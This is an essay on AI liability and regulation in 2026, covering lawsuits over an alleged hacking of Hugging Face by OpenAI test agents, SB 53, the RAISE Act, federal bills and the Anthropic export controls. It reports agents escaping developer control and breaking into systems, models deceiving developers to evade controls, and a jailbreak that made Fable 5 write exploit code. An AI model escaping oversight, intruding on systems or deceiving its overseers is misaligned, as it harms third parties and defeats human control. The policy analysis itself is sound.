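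The argument is stronger when the warning signs come from the same series of tests. The complaint that Bot Mutiny describes alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, three days before the agents turned to Hugging Face. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of trouble in the preceding weeks. The difference between ignoring and missing them could matter a great deal under the CFAA, because courts can treat a defendant who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it, but not one who simply failed to notice.

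Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, is more willing to see a case. He told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it can use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". But the CFAA applies recklessness to the damage, not the access, so a prosecutor would need a different statute or a judge who interprets intent broadly. Frank's example works when a person tells an agent to break in, but it probably fails in the case that actually arose.

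### Lawsuits under state law

State law gives Frank more support. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's hacking law. That law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes access to it. LASST also cites a California provision, in force since 1 January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm".

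That provision removes an excuse, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST also has to show that it was injured itself, because it brought the claim through the state's Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident, an injury that a judge may well find too indirect. LASST wants an injunction and no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

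Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action. Frank's plan has a practical weakness here, because courts can decide who is liable only if somebody sues, and a company may have commercial reasons not to sue a leading developer in its own industry.

A public official can fill that gap. On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a court order a defendant to stop endangering the public. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. On that theory he may not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about this intrusion. OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every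 major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The financial penalty could be small. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that California is asking for $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each occasion counted as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, although courts can count violations in ways that produce far larger sums. An injunction would probably matter more. Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

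Even so, a state official found a plausible claim in old law within four months of the disclosure, roughly as Frank predicted. Ohm told the senators that the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. It has long held the keeper of a wild animal liable for the harm the animal does, however careful the keeper was, and a judge could extend that reasoning to dangerous agents. Waiting to legislate also has an advantage, because a Congress that acted in 2023 might well have had Frank's example in mind and made the person instructing the algorithm liable. Such a law might not have covered the Hugging Face case, in which nobody had instructed the agents to break in.

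Litigation has drawbacks that Frank does not mention. Ohm expects "a lot of confusing case law" and told Liu that a clear statute would be better. He also pointed out that current law does not require AI companies to report attacks on their most advanced models, and courts cannot rule on incidents that nobody discloses. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, though discovery may now force the company to disclose more.

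Courts will not necessarily restrict innovation less than legislators, either. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction blocking OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If a judge granted it, OpenAI, but not its competitors, would be subject to something close to a licensing regime.

### A bill to amend the hacking law

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to amend the CFAA. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that their AI Agent Accountability Act was before the Senate by 1 October. According to 葉, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The bill also covers people who operate agents recklessly, and it would let state attorneys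 general prosecute. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

The bill closes the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed. A prosecutor would no longer have to prove that someone knew about the intrusion, only that the developer should have known what its agent could do. Developers of the most capable models could hardly deny that now, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Judges would still have plenty to decide, as Frank wanted, but under a standard set by Congress.

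"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is a low standard for sending someone to prison. It would be easier to defend in the civil half of the bill. Bailey raised a different doubt, telling Johnson that even an amendment might not help because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral.

The bill appears to have made no progress by early December. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

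### Harm too large for a lawsuit

All of these cases concern harm that a company could pay for. Frank wanted regulation to start with the risk of extinction, and liability could not compensate anyone after an extinction because no one would be left to sue or to pay damages.

If people survive a catastrophe, the developer can be made to pay only as much as its assets are worth. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most its own $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. If it cares only about money, it will refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would remove the danger. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It gets worse as the potential harm grows, so liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest harms, which is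 where Frank thinks the law should start.

Ohm proposes strict liability for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would have to pay even if victims could not prove intent or carelessness, but it might not have enough money to cover the harm. Compulsory insurance would help, up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

Supporters of liability can answer that precautions against smaller harms also help prevent catastrophes. A secure testing environment and close monitoring would have protected Hugging Face, and they would also make a far more dangerous escape less likely. If small break-ins are expensive, a developer has a reason to pay for both precautions. Senator Dick Durbin made the general point about a related bill, saying that the right to sue "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", in a statement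 from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

This works well for accidents that vary in severity, such as escapes from testing. It works less well for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the first incident that leads to a lawsuit might already be the catastrophe. The small incidents also have to be expensive enough to outweigh the pressure to move quickly. Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) warned that one developer's irresponsible practices could weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. No court appears to have ordered any company to pay anything for the break-ins of 2026.

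## Can narrow rules reduce catastrophic risk without shutting out competitors?

Frank wanted to supplement the courts with a few narrow rules that would take effect before any harm occurred, without protecting the companies already in the lead. Governments have since adopted several measures that resemble his, but that is not evidence that he caused them. For example, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department published draft merger guidelines nine days after his commentary, so they must have started writing them long before.

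### What became of the recommendations

Senators held the nine AI Insight Forums that Schumer had planned between September and December 2023. Omaar wrote her statement for the session on doomsday scenarios. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence. Frank had hoped the forums would develop specific safeguards, but on the gravest risks the roadmap mostly asked Senate committees to work on testing and consider rules. Congress never passed the comprehensive legislation that Schumer wanted.

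In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission decided not to write a rule on AI in campaign advertisements. It said that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as a candidate or party applies whatever technology the impostor uses. This matches Frank's view of how most law should work but not his specific proposal for election advertising, because a ban on fraud does not require advertisers to tell viewers that AI made a video.

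States have introduced the disclosure rules for chatbots. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) list laws in California and New York that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Utah has a broader law on businesses that use AI with customers. These laws do not provide the warnings about risks and limits that Frank wanted from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which does not appear to have acted.

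| Recommendation | Status in December 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Forums that develop safeguards | Adopted in another form | Nine forums led to a roadmap without specific safeguards |
| A technical rule based on Bing's conversation limit | Apparently not adopted | The nearest rule is California's requirement that companion chatbots remind minors to take breaks |
| Chief AI safety officer | Apparently not adopted | California requires "internal governance practices" but no particular officer |
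| Certificates for research managers | Apparently not adopted | A federal bill would license outside auditors instead |
| Deadlines from Congress for agencies' AI plans | Adopted in another form | In 2025 the White House told agencies to publish AI strategies, mainly about their own use of AI |
| Sector-specific rules | Adopted in part | The Food and Drug Administration, for example, issued guidance in 2024 on updating medical devices that use AI |
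| More AI experts in agencies | Adopted in another form, then dropped | President Biden ordered a hiring drive in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Guidance on mergers of AI companies | Adopted in another form | The Federal Trade Commission issued merger guidelines for all industries and studied AI partnerships |
| Disclosure of AI in campaign advertisements | Not adopted by the Federal Election Commission | Some states passed their own laws |
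| Disclosures by chatbots | Adopted in another form | State laws require some chatbots to disclose that they are AI |
| Wider export controls | Adopted in another form, then lifted | The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 |

Legislators who worried about catastrophe passed over the safety officer and the certificates, and chose to make developers publish their safety plans.

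### California's two attempts

California first tried a much stricter approach with Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a developer would have needed a safety protocol before training began, the ability to shut the model down, and an outside auditor. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model did serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

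Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The new law drops most of the strict standards Newsom had objected to. It does little about his complaint that SB 1047 overlooked small models, because it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a second one based on revenue.

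The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition covers far more than extinction, which the law does not mention.

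Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold is a "frontier developer". The developer must publish, before or at release, a short report on the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish staff who warn the authorities about it.

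A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliated companies. It must publish a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. If it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

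### A start-up beside a large laboratory

Suppose a laboratory with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. All of these duties apply to it. A start-up with 30 employees and $40 million in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. It has no duties as a frontier developer and does not even have to report an incident.

Now suppose the start-up raises $2 billion from investors and trains its next model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It becomes a frontier developer, but not a large one, because money from investors does not count as revenue. It must publish the short report and disclose critical incidents, but it does not have to assess whether its model could help someone make a weapon. The $1 million penalty applies only to large developers.

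The law protects small companies, as Frank wanted, but it uses size as a stand-in for danger. If the start-up had instead found a training method four times as efficient, its first model would have matched one that used to take 2 × 10^26 operations, and the law would still have exempted it. The legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need more legislation. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the thresholds every year, but only the legislature can change them.

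Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, criticized the revenue threshold, arguing that the law should depend on a model's risk and not on its developer's size. All three cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built an influential model. They are right about the risk, but removing the threshold would give smaller frontier developers the same duties as the largest companies, which is how regulation begins to shut out competitors. A better version would require a small developer to run a few tests for dangerous abilities, and would add further duties only if the results were alarming.

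The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Legislators narrowed some categories to events that cause actual harm, so loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known. It might still qualify under another category, for models that deceive their developer to get around controls. But that category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, and the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk. A law meant to give early warning should make clear whether a developer had to report that attack.

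### New York's version

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version omits the original's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

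The March 2026 amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. Both use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the legislature also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York still goes further in some ways. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write additional rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay fees to fund the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The fees are the opposite of a regulatory moat, because they fall on established companies rather than start-ups. The office's power to write rules could matter more in the long run,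 because the office can respond to a new danger without waiting for another bill.

### The federal bills

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which follows the same model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would require safety frameworks from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and fine violators up to $1 million a day. It would also override state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not those on how people use them.

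The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, and the same two members introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes a threshold of 10^26 operations that the Commerce Department could adjust, and heavier duties for larger developers. The very largest would have to hire federally licensed independent auditors. This requirement is closer to Frank's certificates than anything California requires, but it would license a laboratory's auditors rather than its managers.

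Both remain proposals. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees and does not appear to have become law by early December. Like Hawley's bill on AI agents, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In California, Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems. Legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 a year earlier.

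### The June 2026 export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply. Export controls were first used against particular models a year later.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, who could use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in America as a "deemed export". Anthropic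 could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from China.

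On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing.

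The episode is an imperfect test of Frank's idea because he wanted to exclude entities from a few hostile countries, while the order excluded every foreigner. A narrower order would have been easier to follow, since a company can refuse customers in a particular country. But a hostile state can use a front company elsewhere, and stricter identity checks would burden everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that business customers might have to trace every internal tool that sent requests to the models. A bank could do this far more easily than a company of ten people.

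For 18 days, export controls, one of Frank's "quick wins", worked much like a licensing regime, but without any published test that Anthropic could have passed. The letter that ended the restrictions said a licence was "no longer required", as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear". No such process existed, so officials used the broad power they had. Frank prefers to leave gaps in the rules until they become obvious. The drawback is that a government in a hurry will fill them with whatever law is available.

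### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

The order worked, in the narrow sense, because Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, so the company can refuse any request. People download the files of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines, with no connection to the developer. The developer may not know who has the files, and anyone who has them can make more copies. An order could make an American developer delete its own copy and stop offering downloads, but it could not remove copies held in other countries. US export rules also generally don't cover software that its owner has already published.

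Controls on an open model can therefore work only before its release, and only on developers that American law can reach. One day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that anyone may download and use commercially. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was not a coincidence. Z.ai could hardly have trained the model in a day, but it may well have chosen the release date and the advertising to take advantage of Anthropic's trouble.

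They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, so the order can't explain it. The rise still supports their larger point that foreign customers have alternatives.

### Who pays, and for how much safety

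Supporters of the state laws think the rules burden companies very little. Anthropic, which backed SB 53, told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety disclosures to compete. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue more generally in *Radical Optionality* that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to China, where developers had registered more than 700 generative models with the authorities by the end of 2025. That is evidence that review before release can coexist with a busy industry, although it does not show how many companies gave up.

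The worry about a regulatory moat is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose compliance takes ten specialists and costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a laboratory with $10 billion, 1% for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and 12.5% for a start-up with $40 million. The threshold removes what would be a serious barrier for the start-up by exempting it, and a company that has just crossed the line can probably afford 1%. A law that exempts smaller companies also avoids a familiar and reasonable objection to licensing, made on Emerson Collective's *Technically Optimistic Podcast*, that large technology companies favour licensing because it would lock out smaller ones.

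These figures are invented because the debate in California included few real ones. In the committee's quotations, neither Anthropic nor the business groups estimated the cost of complying. The groups did call $1 million an excessive fine for a possible paperwork error, but that is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. The effect on competition will be hard to measure for some time, because SB 53 has applied for only eleven months, New York's law has not taken effect, and most of the companies with the heaviest duties had already published safety frameworks. A useful study would look for developers that kept their training just under 10^26 operations, or for investors who avoided companies likely to exceed that threshold.

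The critics who find these duties too weak have the better argument. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, but sets no standard for that decision. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little, and it can change the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, similarly said that the Great American AI Act would not keep Americans safe from advanced AI and did not justify overriding state laws.

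Publishing safety frameworks has some value because employees can report a company that breaks its promises, and regulators can see which company's framework is weakest. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. But SB 53 would not let California stop a large developer from releasing a model that could help a novice start a pandemic, if the developer followed its framework and reported its tests honestly.
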